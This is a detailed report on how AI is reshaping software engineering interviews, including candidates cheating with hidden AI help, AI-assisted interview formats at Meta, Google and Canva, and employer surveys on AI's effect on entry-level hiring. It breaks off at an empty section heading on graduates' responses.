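In the older format, a candidate solves short programming puzzles alone while an interviewer watches, often over a video call. Meta usually gave candidates two puzzles in 45 minutes, according to dglearning's *Inside Meta's New AI-Enabled Coding Round*. A classic puzzle asks the candidate to reverse a linked list, a chain of items in which each item records only where the next one is. Engineers call these puzzles "LeetCode questions", after a practice website that has a huge stock of them.

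Few engineers solve interview-style coding puzzles at work. Software Engineering Daily's *The Technical Interview Is Broken* (2026) describes the puzzles as a proxy for job performance. Employers hoped that someone who could find an efficient method under pressure and explain it would also cope with real code. Prepfully, which coaches candidates, says in its guide *Google Software Engineer Coding Interview* that Google's interviewers score algorithms, coding, communication and problem solving. Of these, only the coding score depends mainly on the finished code.

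Coding interviews had problems before AI. People could memorise the popular puzzles, and Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, cites experiments in which being watched raised candidates' stress and lowered their performance. Romaniuk also checked 945 published practice questions and found that most of them test knowledge an ordinary software project could use. Romaniuk argues that the problem is that firms test far more topics than the vacancy needs, under artificial conditions. Romaniuk also surveyed 911 people, who recalled interviews growing longer and more burdensome since 2005. This evidence is weaker because every respondent gave the same answer to four different questions about each period, which is unlikely if they were answering carefully.

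AI has made coding interview puzzles easy to solve. Newton reports in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that Canva, which makes design software, ran its own interview questions through AI tools and got correct, well-documented solutions in seconds. A candidate on a video call can read such a solution off a second screen.

### What hidden help does to a pass

Suppose, as an invented example, that 400 people apply for a job and 100 of them are strong engineers. Without AI, 80% of the strong candidates and 30% of the weak ones pass the interview. With hidden AI help, those rates rise to 95% and 85%, so the share of strong engineers among those who pass falls from about 47% to 27%.

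| | Strong candidates who pass (of 100) | Weak candidates who pass (of 300) | Chance that someone who passes is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80 | 90 | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% |
| Hidden AI help | 95 | 255 | 95 ÷ 350 = 27% |

An employer who hired at random would get a strong engineer 25% of the time, so an interview that leads to a strong hire 27% of the time is hardly worth holding. AI helps weak candidates much more than strong ones, because most strong candidates would have passed without it.

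If only a fifth of the weak candidates used hidden AI and everyone else were honest, 123 weak candidates would pass instead of 90, and a candidate who passed would have a 39% chance of being a strong engineer. About a quarter of the 203 people who passed (51) would have cheated.

The same arithmetic shows why interviewers now ask so many follow-up questions. In the case where everyone has hidden help, the interviewer could ask each person who solved the puzzle to explain the code. If 90% of the strong candidates and 40% of the weak ones can do this, about 86 strong and 102 weak candidates remain, and the chance that a remaining candidate is strong rises back to 46%.

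### How common cheating is

The survey that people cite most often comes from interviewing.io, a company that runs practice interviews. Gergely Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #146*, part of the newsletter that also described the token leaderboards, published the first results. The 63 respondents conduct interviews for their employers: 45 at the biggest technology firms, 7 at somewhat younger ones such as Uber and Stripe, and 11 at startups. Among those at the large firms, 81% had suspected a candidate of using AI to cheat and 31% had caught one. (The company's founder, Lerner, in *How is AI changing interview processes?*, counts 67 responses.)

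These are percentages of interviewers, so they don't show what share of candidates cheat. If interviewers caught one candidate in every hundred, about 31% of those who had held 37 interviews would have caught at least one. The sample is also small, since 31% of the large-firm group is about 16 people. All of them have ties to a company that sells interview practice.

Other figures are less reliable. Karat's *AI and the Future of Interviewing* reports a fivefold increase in detected cheating over two years. Karat conducts interviews for employers, and some of the increase may come from its interviewers getting better at spotting cheating. It also sells the live interviews it recommends as the remedy. In Britain, 92% of employers surveyed by the Institute of Student Employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, according to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026).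 That figure covers all kinds of jobs and misconduct, and it doesn't separate suspected cases from confirmed ones.

Interviewers' suspicions of AI use are unreliable. In *Four Years of GenAI*, Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 people who hire software engineers in ten countries. Only 27% were very or extremely confident that they could tell real skill from AI-assisted work in their interviews. One said of suspicious material that "it's hard to prove". A Manchester recruiter told Tech Times UK to watch for delays, filler phrases and unnatural language, but nervous candidates and those interviewing in a second language also pause. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates cheat, and an interviewer suspects seven of them and one in ten of the honest candidates. Nine of the 16 suspects would be innocent.

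### Firms that forbid AI

In July 2025, Anthropic replaced its blanket ban on applicants using AI with rules for each hiring stage (Fortune, 2025). Under Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, applicants should write the first draft of an application themselves and may then use Claude to polish it. They may also use Claude to research the company and rehearse answers. They must complete take-home tests and live interviews without it unless Anthropic tells them otherwise. In live interviews, the company wants to see how people think in real time. The ban on AI in live interviews was still in place in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*.

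Felix Rieseberg, an Anthropic manager who has led engineering on Claude's website and the desktop version of Claude Code, wrote in October 2026 that he had stopped giving coding interviews because Claude does better than most applicants (TechSpot, *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them*, 2026). He also told junior engineers that "hunger beats tenure" (Cawley, *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews*, 2026). This is one manager's practice and has not changed the company's rules for candidates, who should still expect to work without AI unless Anthropic gives permission.

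Other employers have similar rules. Fidelity, the investment company, lets candidates use AI for formatting a CV, proofreading and practice, but not in assessments or interviews unless it instructs them to, and it may disqualify people who break the rule (Fidelity's *AI Guidelines for Candidates*). Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, updated its rules in May 2026. Candidates may use AI on a CV if the result is accurate, and to research a take-home assignment, but they have to answer questions about their work live. For some engineering roles, Datadog holds AI-assisted coding interviews, in which it may expect candidates to use the tools, and it tells them so in advance. Datadog bans AI in all other live interviews, and using it without permission can end the application.

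The trading firm Jane Street wrote in *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* (November 2026) that most of its engineers use AI every day. Over the summer, it began trying out new interview rounds for university candidates, with less code-writing and more software design, code checking and use of AI. Most rounds are still traditional ones without AI.

Interviewers who forbid AI mostly want to see what a candidate can do unaided. One of the 24 respondents in Mahmoud and colleagues' study argued that people without the baseline skills cannot develop good software using AI alone, while another admitted that the questions were out of date. Half of the respondents allowed AI in technical interviews, but with a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) cites a larger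 survey by CoderPad, which makes software for running coding interviews, in which 34% of hiring leaders banned AI from interviews and assessments. Demir warns against treating a vendor's figure as a precise measure of the industry.

### Watching more closely, or meeting in person

Meta did the most to enforce a ban on AI. By September 2025, in nearly all types of interview, its interviewers had to record whether they suspected cheating and justify any suspicion. In most interviews, candidates had to share their whole screen and turn off background blur. Only 11% of the big-firm interviewers Lerner surveyed said their employer used software to detect cheating, and nearly all of those worked at Meta. However, CoderPad told Lerner that it had switched on monitoring for all its customers to detect when someone pastes in text or leaves the browser tab, so some interviewers may not have known their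 employer used it.

Interviewing in person keeps candidates from using a second screen. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in June 2025 that the company wanted to make sure "the fundamentals are there". Lerner reports that by October Google had finished a trial at its largest engineering sites, with two virtual rounds followed by three or four in person, and planned to extend this format to all software engineering jobs within two or three months. Half of the interviewers at the biggest firms expected their employers to return to in-person interviews too, but one at Meta said that the company had already tried this and that it was "a total failure". Employers have to pay for flights, hotels and rooms, so Orosz expects even firms that return to in-person interviews to keep the early screening rounds remote.

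### Changing the questions

None of the big-firm interviewers in the interviewing.io survey said their company had dropped algorithm puzzles, but 58% had changed which ones they asked. Some Amazon interviewers write variants of known problems. Google interviewers described vague questions with many parts and more than one right answer. A Microsoft interviewer picks questions that tend to lead AI tools to a recognisable wrong answer. Orosz concluded that the questions "really are tougher", but by Lerner's count only 21% of interviewers at the biggest firms were deliberately asking harder ones.

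Slightly changing a LeetCode question does little to prevent cheating with AI. In an earlier experiment, Lerner's company had people cheat with ChatGPT in practice interviews, and those who got lightly altered LeetCode questions did about as well as those who got the originals. Only fully custom questions made cheating less effective. The AI models in that experiment were far weaker than those of 2026, so a custom puzzle probably gives less protection now. Follow-up questions may stay effective for longer. Interviewers ask what would happen if they deleted a certain line, or return to an earlier question five minutes later to see whether the answer is the same.

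Employers disagree on whether to use take-home tests. Startups in the survey were abandoning them because AI does them so well. But ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company owned by Cisco, moved towards them in 2025 after AI cheating had made its coding rounds unreliable, and it chose tasks meant to test thinking (Hatch, 2026, *Ghosts in the Interview Loop and Avoiding AI Taylorism*). A take-home test can still work if the candidate has to defend it in conversation afterwards, as Datadog requires.

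### Meta's AI-assisted round, step by step

Three-quarters of Lerner's respondents believed that allowing AI would let weaker candidates pass. They would be right if interviews otherwise stayed the same, because a puzzle that AI solves in seconds can't separate strong candidates from weak ones, whether they use AI secretly or openly. Firms that allow AI therefore have to set bigger tasks, of which Meta's is the best documented.

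404 Media reported in 2025 that Meta would let some candidates use an AI assistant in coding interviews. Meta was asking staff to volunteer as mock candidates, and a spokesperson said it "should be no surprise" that a company focused on AI for its engineers was testing the same tools with applicants (HR Grapevine's *Meta to let candidates use AI during coding interviews* (2025)). According to an internal message, another reason for the format was that it makes cheating with AI less effective.

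Meta's pilot of its AI-enabled coding interview began in October 2025. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from candidates who talked to people who sell interview preparation. *Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview* is the main source, written by King, a former Meta engineer who co-founded the site Hello Interview. The candidates are not a random sample, but their accounts agree on the main points.

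The round lasts 60 minutes and replaces one of the two coding interviews in the final stage, so candidates still face a traditional puzzle without AI. They work in a CoderPad window with the project's files on the left, the code editor in the middle, and the instructions and AI chat on the right. The assistant can read the files but cannot change them, so the candidate must type or paste in any code. Candidates can switch between AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. All the models King lists date from 2024 or 2025.

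The interviewer spends the first five or six minutes explaining the platform. The candidate then works through one extended problem in code that somebody else wrote.

In the first phase, the candidate fixes a bug. In one interview for a very senior post, the program was meant to find its way through a maze but kept going in circles. Someone had added a safety check that stopped it with an error after 10,000 steps. The proper fix was to make the program remember the squares it had visited. Some interviewers forbid AI in this phase, and others let the candidate choose whether to use it.

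In the second phase the candidate builds the main feature, and interviewers expect them to use AI. King's candidates estimated that the feature takes at least 120 lines of code, more than a traditional puzzle. In the maze problem, the feature can be gates that let the program through in only one direction. One woman who received an offer told the AI to start with a single basic function so that she could review it easily, and she explained what she intended to do to the interviewer before each prompt.

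The third phase uses larger inputs that make the earlier solution too slow. In a problem about choosing words with as many different letters as possible, one test file has many short words and another has fewer, much longer ones, so the best method differs between them. King reports that candidates who noticed this and explained the trade-off scored well, even if they couldn't build both versions. Several people who didn't finish this phase still got offers.

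In its AI-assisted coding interview, Meta scores problem solving, code quality, verification and communication, as it does in its traditional coding interviews, but not prompting skill. Wahome, who used to work at Meta, writes in *Using AI in Meta's AI-assisted coding interview (with real prompts and examples)* that Meta's preparation material tells candidates that using AI is optional and will not affect the result. Wahome nevertheless thinks that using it well gives an edge. An internal source told King that candidates "should use AI" but must show they understand the code.

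Meta now uses the round for software engineers and engineering managers, up to senior levels E7 and M2. In 2026 it was extending the round to all back-end and operations roles, according to dglearning. One anonymous candidate on Glassdoor reported having the round in February 2026, in a final stage that also included a machine-learning design interview.

Several of King's candidates found the assistant much less helpful in the interview than in the practice version. One saw a Claude model repeatedly fail at a simple maze problem that it had handled well when the candidate was practicing. King thinks Meta probably instructs the assistant not to point out bugs or volunteer complete solutions. Meta has not confirmed this, and some candidates noticed no difference. If King is right, the round tests whether candidates can catch a poor assistant's mistakes, which is a useful part of AI fluency,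 but it shows less about how they would work with the much stronger agents that Meta's engineers use.

### Google and others

Google began testing its own AI-assisted coding interview in the spring of 2026, for junior and mid-level jobs on some American teams. Shibu (2026), in *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews*, describes an internal document on the pilot that Business Insider had seen. Candidates read, debug and improve existing code, and the only AI model they can use is Google's Gemini. According to Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview* (2026), Google calls the format "human-led, AI-assisted" in the document.

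Unlike Meta, Google explicitly scores AI fluency, which the document defines as prompt engineering (writing good instructions for the AI), checking output and debugging. A candidate who did excellent work without using the AI assistant could do well at Meta, but a Google interviewer would have little to score for AI fluency.

The underlying task predates the pilot. Exponent, which also sells interview preparation, spoke to a candidate for an engineering manager job at Google who had 45 minutes to find and fix the bugs in more than 200 lines of code. The code was in an ordinary document, and the candidate could not run it or use AI.

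Canva went further than either company. In June 2025 it began expecting candidates for several kinds of engineering job to use AI, and it replaced its computer science screening interview with an AI-assisted one. The questions are deliberately vague. Newton's example is to build a control system for aircraft taking off and landing at a busy airport, and candidates have to ask what the system should do before they prompt the AI. Some of Canva's engineers worried that the company was giving up rigour for "vibe-coding sessions", in which people accept whatever the AI writes. Newton says they changed their minds once they learned that technical depth was still required.

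LinkedIn tells candidates to work out the solution themselves and use AI for tedious parts such as test cases, according to an earlier version of King's guide. DoorDash has tried letting candidates share their screens and work with full coding agents. CoderPad told Lerner in 2025 that 20–30% of its customers were using AI in interviews. Its chief executive, Amanda Richardson, said the tasks in these interviews involve 1,000 to 2,000 lines of existing code and can't be finished in the time allowed without AI. She also said that every team she could think of still cared whether candidates could code.

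### What assessors look for

Across these firms, interviewers describe much the same behaviour:

- Breaking the problem down. Canva's best candidates asked about the requirements first, then gave the AI small, well-defined tasks and kept control of the whole.
- Reviewing the output. Farhan Thawar of Shopify, who lets candidates use whatever tools they like, asks them whether the code the AI has just written is any good.
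- Testing. The interviewers in King's account want candidates to run the code after each step and try unusual cases before moving on.
- Explaining the code. Jenney, in *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, interviewed for a startup that allowed unlimited AI, and found that about 20% of candidates could not say how their own working solutions worked.

Thawar also watches for candidates who can't stop prompting. He has seen some repeatedly ask the AI to fix a mistake they could have corrected by changing one character. He wants engineers to use AI for 90–95% of the work and to be able to fix the rest themselves. But he told Orosz that candidates who use no AI usually do much worse than those who do.

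GitLab, which makes software for storing and reviewing code, used to have candidates review somebody else's code in its interview. GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* estimates that AI can now find 90–99% of common code issues, so interviewers could no longer tell whether a candidate had good judgement or was relying on a good tool. GitLab wants the new interview to test design judgement, clear communication of intent and awareness of what AI gets wrong.

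### Whether these interviews predict good work

No published study shows that AI-assisted interviews predict job performance. Newton writes that Canva's interviews are giving "strong predictive signals" but provides no data, and Meta and Google have published none either.

The indirect evidence is moderately encouraging. Personnel researchers have long found that structured interviews, which use the same questions and scoring for everyone, are among the better predictors of job performance. Work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, also ranked high in a well-known older analysis. Repairing unfamiliar code with an AI assistant is closer to an engineer's daily work than reversing a linked list is. But Romaniuk notes that newer research has substantially revised the older estimates. Employers can observe job performance only for the people they hired, who mostly scored well, and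 the older estimates adjusted too much for the missing candidates.

Current formats are also not very structured. For example, if one Meta interviewer bans AI in the first phase and another allows it, their candidates take different tests.

A large employer could settle the matter by keeping each new engineer's interview scores and comparing them with the quality of their work a year or two later. If the true correlation among the people it hired were 0.3, about 85 hires would usually be enough to detect it. Measuring quality would be harder, particularly at firms whose performance ratings may have reflected AI usage counts. AI tools will also have changed by the time the results arrive.

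### Unequal tools and unequal practice

Meta and Google give every candidate the same assistant, so nobody gains an advantage during the interview by paying for a better one. Canva and Shopify let candidates use the tools they prefer, which is more realistic but favors candidates who can afford the best ones.

Unequal access to practice before the interview is a larger problem. Engineers at firms such as Salesforce practise at their employer's expense, while unemployed graduates have to pay for tools or use free ones. Canva found that candidates with little AI experience often struggled because they were poor at judging when the AI was wrong, not because they couldn't code. It now warns candidates in advance and recommends practising with the tools.

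Whether it is unfair to test candidates on AI use depends on how quickly people can learn the skill. An employer has good reason to test for it if it takes years to learn, but if a capable programmer can pick it up in a month on the job, the test rejects people for lacking something the firm could easily have taught them. Jane Street seems to believe the skill can be learned quickly, since it tells candidates that they don't need a worked-out method for using agents and that it can recognise good instincts for building software in an interview without AI.

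Preparation companies also widen the gap between candidates. An internal source told King that Meta uses only about nine problems, and King's site lists the ones candidates report. A candidate who has studied the list may recognize the problem, such as a maze, while another reads the code for the first time. Meta reduces this advantage by offering every candidate a practice session on the same platform, with a puzzle that several people found harder than the one in the interview.

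The alternatives also have drawbacks for candidates. In-person rounds require travel. Linear, which makes project-management software, pays applicants to work with a team for several days on a real project, using whatever AI tools they like. This closely resembles the job, but applicants who are already employed must take those days off.

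## What employers say in surveys and hiring announcements

Meta, Google and Canva are unusual employers, so their interviews are weak evidence of what a bank, a hospital or a builder wants. Surveys cover thousands of ordinary firms, but most combine all jobs, and a big change in software hiring can be too small to notice in the total. Suppose a company of 1,000 people employs 20 software engineers, six of them juniors. If it halves the number of juniors because of AI, its workforce shrinks by 0.3%, and its finance chief could honestly answer a survey by saying that AI has had no effect on employment.

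### Headcount across all jobs

Economists working with several central banks ran the largest of these surveys, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs funded the work. Executives estimated AI's effect on their own firm's employment by choosing one of five answers, from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%.

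More than 90% of the executives surveyed said AI had not affected employment over the previous three years. For the next three years, 63% expected no effect, 26% expected AI to reduce employment and about 11% expected it to add jobs. Counting small changes as 2.5% and large ones as 7.5%, Yotzov and colleagues estimated that executives expected an average cut of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. The cut British executives expected grew from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% within a year.

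The Bank of England also asked some of the British firms that expected job cuts how they would make them. About two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, and the rest from more departures. Only a small part of the British sample was asked this question, but if their answers are right, much of the effect will fall on people looking for a first job.

These executives' predictions of sales and employment a year ahead have tracked what later happened. Predicting AI's effect is harder because nobody can observe how many people a firm would have employed without it.

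American finance chiefs gave similar answers. In *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), respondents on average saw almost no effect of AI on headcount in 2025 and expected almost none in 2026, although large companies expected to employ 0.8% fewer people. The paper draws on 748 responses collected between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 603 came from the regular CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, and the rest came from members of a finance executives' association, Nasdaq-listed firms and Duke alumni.

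Fortune (2026), citing the same research, reported that 44% of finance chiefs planned some AI-related job cuts. Those cuts would total about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4% of jobs across the economy. The two percentages give very different impressions because many firms plan to cut a few jobs each.

### Plans and what firms later did

The New York Fed has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August since 2024, so firms' plans can be compared with what they later did. The table covers service firms that use AI or, for hiring plans, those that intended to use it. The data come from two posts on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog: *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

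| Because of AI, service firms | Expected in August 2024 | Reported in August 2025 | Expected in August 2025 | Reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laid off workers | about 13% | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| hired fewer workers | not asked | 12% | nearly 25% | 15% |

In both years, far fewer firms laid people off than had expected to. The comparison is imperfect because each question covers six months. In August 2025, firms gave their plans through about February 2026, but in August 2026 they reported layoffs only since that February, so the survey would have missed a layoff in November 2025.

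Hiring cuts were more common than layoffs, and they spread between 2025 and 2026. The share of AI-using service firms that had hired fewer people because of AI rose only from 12% to 15%, but the share of service firms using AI rose from 40% to 61%. Multiplying these shares gives the proportion of all service firms that had hired less because of AI, which was about 5% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. By the same calculation, the proportion that had hired more because of AI rose from about 4% to 8%. In the 2025 survey, both the extra hiring and the cuts were concentrated in jobs that require a degree.

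In May 2026, the Dallas Fed asked 313 Texas executives, "On net, how has the use of AI affected employment at your firm?" Of the 203 who used AI, 10% said it had reduced their need for workers and 76% said it had made no difference (Dallas Fed, *Special Questions*, 2026). But 29% expected it to reduce their need over the next few years, and another 20% expected it to change the type of workers they needed but not the number.

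Other surveys also found small effects so far:

- In a Philadelphia Fed survey of 95 firms from October 2025, about 70% of those using generative AI said their need for workers had not changed, and about 17% said only the type of worker had, according to hapticpaper's *Has Generative Artificial Intelligence Adoption Impacted Labor Demand at Third District Firms?* (2026). Since only half the firms used generative AI, 17% is about eight firms.
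- Nearly half of the firms that the St. Louis Fed surveyed in May 2026 expected no noticeable effect on staffing over the following year, as TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* reported.
- In Britain, Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026) cites an official business survey in which 4% of firms using AI reported reductions. Since 23% of firms used it, that is about 1% of all firms.

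Firms sometimes underestimate how much AI they will adopt. The Richmond Fed found that by 2026 businesses in its region had adopted more AI than they had predicted in 2024. A software subscription is quick to buy and easy to cancel, while dismissing people is slow and expensive, and a firm that wants a smaller staff can often wait for people to leave.

### Software and technical jobs

None of these surveys reports separate figures for junior software engineers. The closest is the CFO survey's question about the make-up of the workforce. According to CFO Dive, finance chiefs expected the share of technical roles (engineers, data scientists and analysts, among others) to rise by 0.62% in 2026 and 1.35% by 2028, and routine clerical work to shrink. That suggests companies don't plan to get rid of their engineers. But a company that replaced two juniors with three seniors would also report a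 rising technical share, so a beginner can't learn much from the answer.

Yotzov and colleagues give British results by industry. Firms in information and communications, the sector that includes most software companies, expected the largest productivity gain from AI, 2.8% over three years. Firms in wholesale and retail expected the largest job cuts (2%), followed by hotels and restaurants (1.8%). Many engineers work outside the software industry, so these figures are only a rough guide to what engineers' employers expect.

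Some of the Texas executives commented on coding and gave differing accounts. One financial firm listed coders among the jobs or tasks that AI had replaced. An executive whose company used the coding agents Codex and Claude Code described them as support for the development team. An electronics manufacturer's senior software engineer used AI for repetitive work but refused to use it for full-scale coding. One executive reported needing more software support staff because AI had increased software sales.

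An executive at a Texas programming business said that it now finished projects much faster and charged customers less, and that most customers already expected a discount because of AI. The hopeful case for engineers depends on lower prices bringing in more projects, but the executive did not say whether this had happened.

Texas firms have not yet paid much extra for AI skill. Among those that use AI, 71% said it had made the employees who used it more productive than similar colleagues, but only 7% said those employees' wages had grown faster.

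### What graduate recruiters want

The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) surveys American employers that recruit graduates, so its results better reflect the entry-level job market. Its latest figures are in *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026) and come from 185 employers who responded between 12 February and 17 March. Only seven were in the information sector and 18 made computers and electronics, so this is not a survey of software employers either. The sponsor was Jobscan, which sells job-search tools.

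When NACE asked employers whether they were seeking candidates with AI skills, 28% said yes, 43% said no and 29% were unsure. Yet they also reported that 35% of their entry-level jobs required AI skills and that 16.5% of their entry-level job descriptions mentioned them. If all three figures are accurate, employers who want AI skills account for a disproportionately large share of entry-level jobs. Many of them also leave the requirement out of their job descriptions, so an applicant could fail to meet a requirement that was not listed.

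The skills behind these figures are mostly AI fluency. NACE asked the 44 employers who could name the skills they sought to choose from a list: picking the right tool for a task, writing good prompts, analysing and revising AI's output, and developing AI tools to raise productivity. Each was chosen by more than half of these employers, and only the last comes close to building AI.

NACE's *Demand for AI Skills in Entry-level Jobs Nearly Triples Since Fall 2025* compares the 35% with 13.3% the previous autumn (NACE, 2025). The autumn survey went only to NACE members, while 43 of the spring respondents were not members. This difference cannot easily explain the whole rise, because even if members had stayed at 13.3% and every entry-level job at the 43 nonmembers had required AI skills, the simple average across employers would have been 33.5%. But only a fifth of eligible members answered in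 spring, and those interested in AI may have been more willing to respond. The share of job descriptions that mention AI grew much less, from 10.5% to 16.5%.

Of the employers surveyed, 11.4% planned to hire fewer graduates from the class of 2026 than from the previous class, 33.7% planned to hire more, and total graduate hiring was expected to rise by 5.6%. Answers about AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. More than half of the employers had discussed using AI to replace early-career *work*, but only 11% were discussing whether some *positions* might no longer be needed. About 27% said AI had moderately reduced the need for entry-level tasks, and none said it had eliminated that need.

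NACE's survey probably understates the problem for beginners, because employers that have stopped recruiting graduates have little reason to belong to the association or answer its questions.

The most recent employer survey is also about entry-level workers. *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most* (Marken and Malek Ash, 2026), published on 1 December, reports on Gallup's research with the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education. Two-thirds of employers said that AI had changed what they look for in entry-level workers. These employers don't necessarily require AI skills, since some might have responded to AI by caring more about judgement or how people deal with customers.

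Employers also want entry-level candidates to have work experience. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a study by Strada, an education organisation, in which the least popular candidate had perfect grades and academic awards but no work history, which is hard for a graduate to gain without a first job.

### Surveys by firms that sell AI or hiring tools

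Companies that sell something to employers or job seekers tend to publish larger numbers. In the best-known example, the 2024 Work Trend Index from Microsoft and its subsidiary LinkedIn, 66% of business leaders said they wouldn't hire someone without AI skills. The survey covered 31,000 people in 31 countries, far more than NACE's 185 employers, but leaders could agree with the statement whether or not they had ever rejected anyone for that reason. Microsoft also sells the AI tools these leaders would need staff to use. The survey is dated too, since coding agents were barely in use in early 2024.

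ResumeTemplates.com, a site that offers CV templates and career advice, published two alarming results within three weeks. *Nearly Half of Hiring Managers Will Train AI Instead of Hiring* (ResumeTemplates.com, 2026) was about that year's graduates. *1 in 4 Hiring Managers Will Cut Back on Hiring* (ResumeTemplates.com, 2026) then gave a much lower figure for managers who would actually reduce graduate hiring. Both can be true if some managers planned to train AI for one task and still hire as many graduates as before, but then "instead of hiring" is misleading. Even the lower figure is about twice NACE's 11.4%. ResumeTemplates.com makes its money from job seekers, so it benefits when they worry.

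CoderPad's survey found that 34% of hiring leaders ban AI from interviews and assessments. CoderPad has a commercial interest both in employers allowing AI and in their banning it, because it sells a platform for AI-assisted interviews as well as monitoring that helps catch cheats. The sample is more likely to be a problem, because CoderPad can easily reach employers who already run coding interviews on specialist software, and they may not resemble a small firm that hires one developer every two years.

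Yotzov and colleagues warn that paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups such as executives attract impostors, and cite research that found as many as 80% of respondents were impostors. The American executives in their own study answer without pay, and Atlanta Fed staff verify their identities. A marketing survey that recruits hiring managers through a paid online panel runs a much greater risk of including impostors.

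### IBM, Salesforce and Klarna

In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office jobs and that AI could replace about 7,800 of them over five years. Two years later he said that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff, but that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople.

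In February 2026 Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, said the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including in software development. IBM had rewritten the junior developer's job to involve less routine coding and more time with customers. This is the most direct challenge by a large employer to the idea that AI makes beginners unnecessary. But IBM did not say how many entry-level workers it had hired the year before, so the size of the planned increase is unclear. It had also said in November 2025 that it would cut a low single-digit percentage of its worldwide staff. IBM has until the end of 2026 to meet its hiring target.

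Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said on a podcast in December 2024 that the company would add no software engineers in 2025, because AI had made its engineers over 30% more productive. That could still mean hiring engineers to replace those who left. The cuts he later credited to AI were in customer support, which he said in September 2025 had gone from 9,000 people to about 5,000.

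Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, said in December 2024 that the company had stopped hiring about a year earlier because of AI. Klarna was still advertising jobs at the time and said it was filling some essential posts, mainly in engineering. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of customer service, and Klarna began recruiting people for it again.

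### Why plans, announcements and behaviour differ

A company that attributes job cuts to weak sales, or to hiring too many people in 2021, is admitting a mistake. If it says AI made the jobs unnecessary, investors may see the same cuts as progress. Klarna, for example, was preparing to sell its shares to the public. For companies that sell AI, the announcement also advertises their product, and Benioff credited the productivity gain partly to AI that Salesforce sells. Executives gain much less from attributing job cuts to AI in a central bank's questionnaire, which may be one reason so few of them report layoffs because of AI there.

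Companies that are replacing people with AI may also keep quiet about it to avoid frightening staff or attracting politicians' attention. Announced layoffs can therefore overstate or understate AI's effect. Fortune compares the 502,000 job losses that finance chiefs expected for 2026 with the 55,000 layoffs attributed to AI in 2025, a ninefold increase. Because the first figure is a forecast and the second is a count of layoffs blamed on AI, it is unclear how much of the increase is real.

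Survey respondents often don't know what caused a change in hiring. Suppose two engineers leave a team, and the manager replaces only one because money is short and the rest of the team now works faster with AI. The manager might report that AI reduced hiring, that the budget did, or that nothing unusual happened. A finance chief answering the same survey may not know that the job went unfilled.

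Executives can also overestimate what AI is doing. In the CFO survey, companies reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied a much smaller gain. Baslandze and colleagues think better quality and delayed sales explain the gap. If so, the effects on hiring could also be delayed. The same gap would appear if executives mistook a tool that is pleasant to use for one that raises productivity, and they would then also plan job cuts that never happen.

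### How beginners learn when AI takes the small tasks

Yu and Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea for about 50 minutes each about how the work of beginners had changed. They grouped the answers into themes and kept a theme only if both juniors and seniors supported it, or if the disagreement between them was itself the finding. Interviews like these are better suited to studying how people learn than a tick-box survey of finance chiefs.

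The bluntest of the seniors had founded a startup and dismissed many of its junior engineers in late 2025. He said the dismissals had made no difference to productivity, and he could think of nothing a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70) a month. He also said that he could judge AI's output only because of his long experience, that the next generation would lack it, and that nobody had a solution. The paper gives his time in the industry as over twelve years in one place and six or seven in another.

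A senior at a large company disagreed. He said he could now do most of what juniors used to do, but the juniors around him still did and learned much the same things, with AI as an extra tool. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect beginners in large companies, while startups give each task to whoever does it most cheaply. Two people's accounts can't establish that, but it would fit with IBM redesigning its junior jobs instead of abolishing them.

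The students' problem started before they applied for jobs. One tried to do university assignments without AI, but gave up when everyone else was getting nearly perfect marks with it. He got the same grade in two courses, but felt he had learned far more in the one where he couldn't rely on AI. In the other, he said, he had only got better at using GPT. Yu and Moon call this close to a controlled comparison because both courses covered the same subject, but it is one student's judgement of his own progress. His account does show how employers can lose the ability to judge what a graduate knows from a grade.

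A senior engineer at a mid-sized company said that generating code now took little effort but verifying it still took a lot. Beginners used to learn verification, a part of AI fluency, from their own mistakes. Several senior engineers nevertheless expected juniors to arrive with both hands-on experience and AI skills. One thought today's juniors were caught in between, and that children who build things with AI from an early age would start work at a senior level.

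### How graduates are responding

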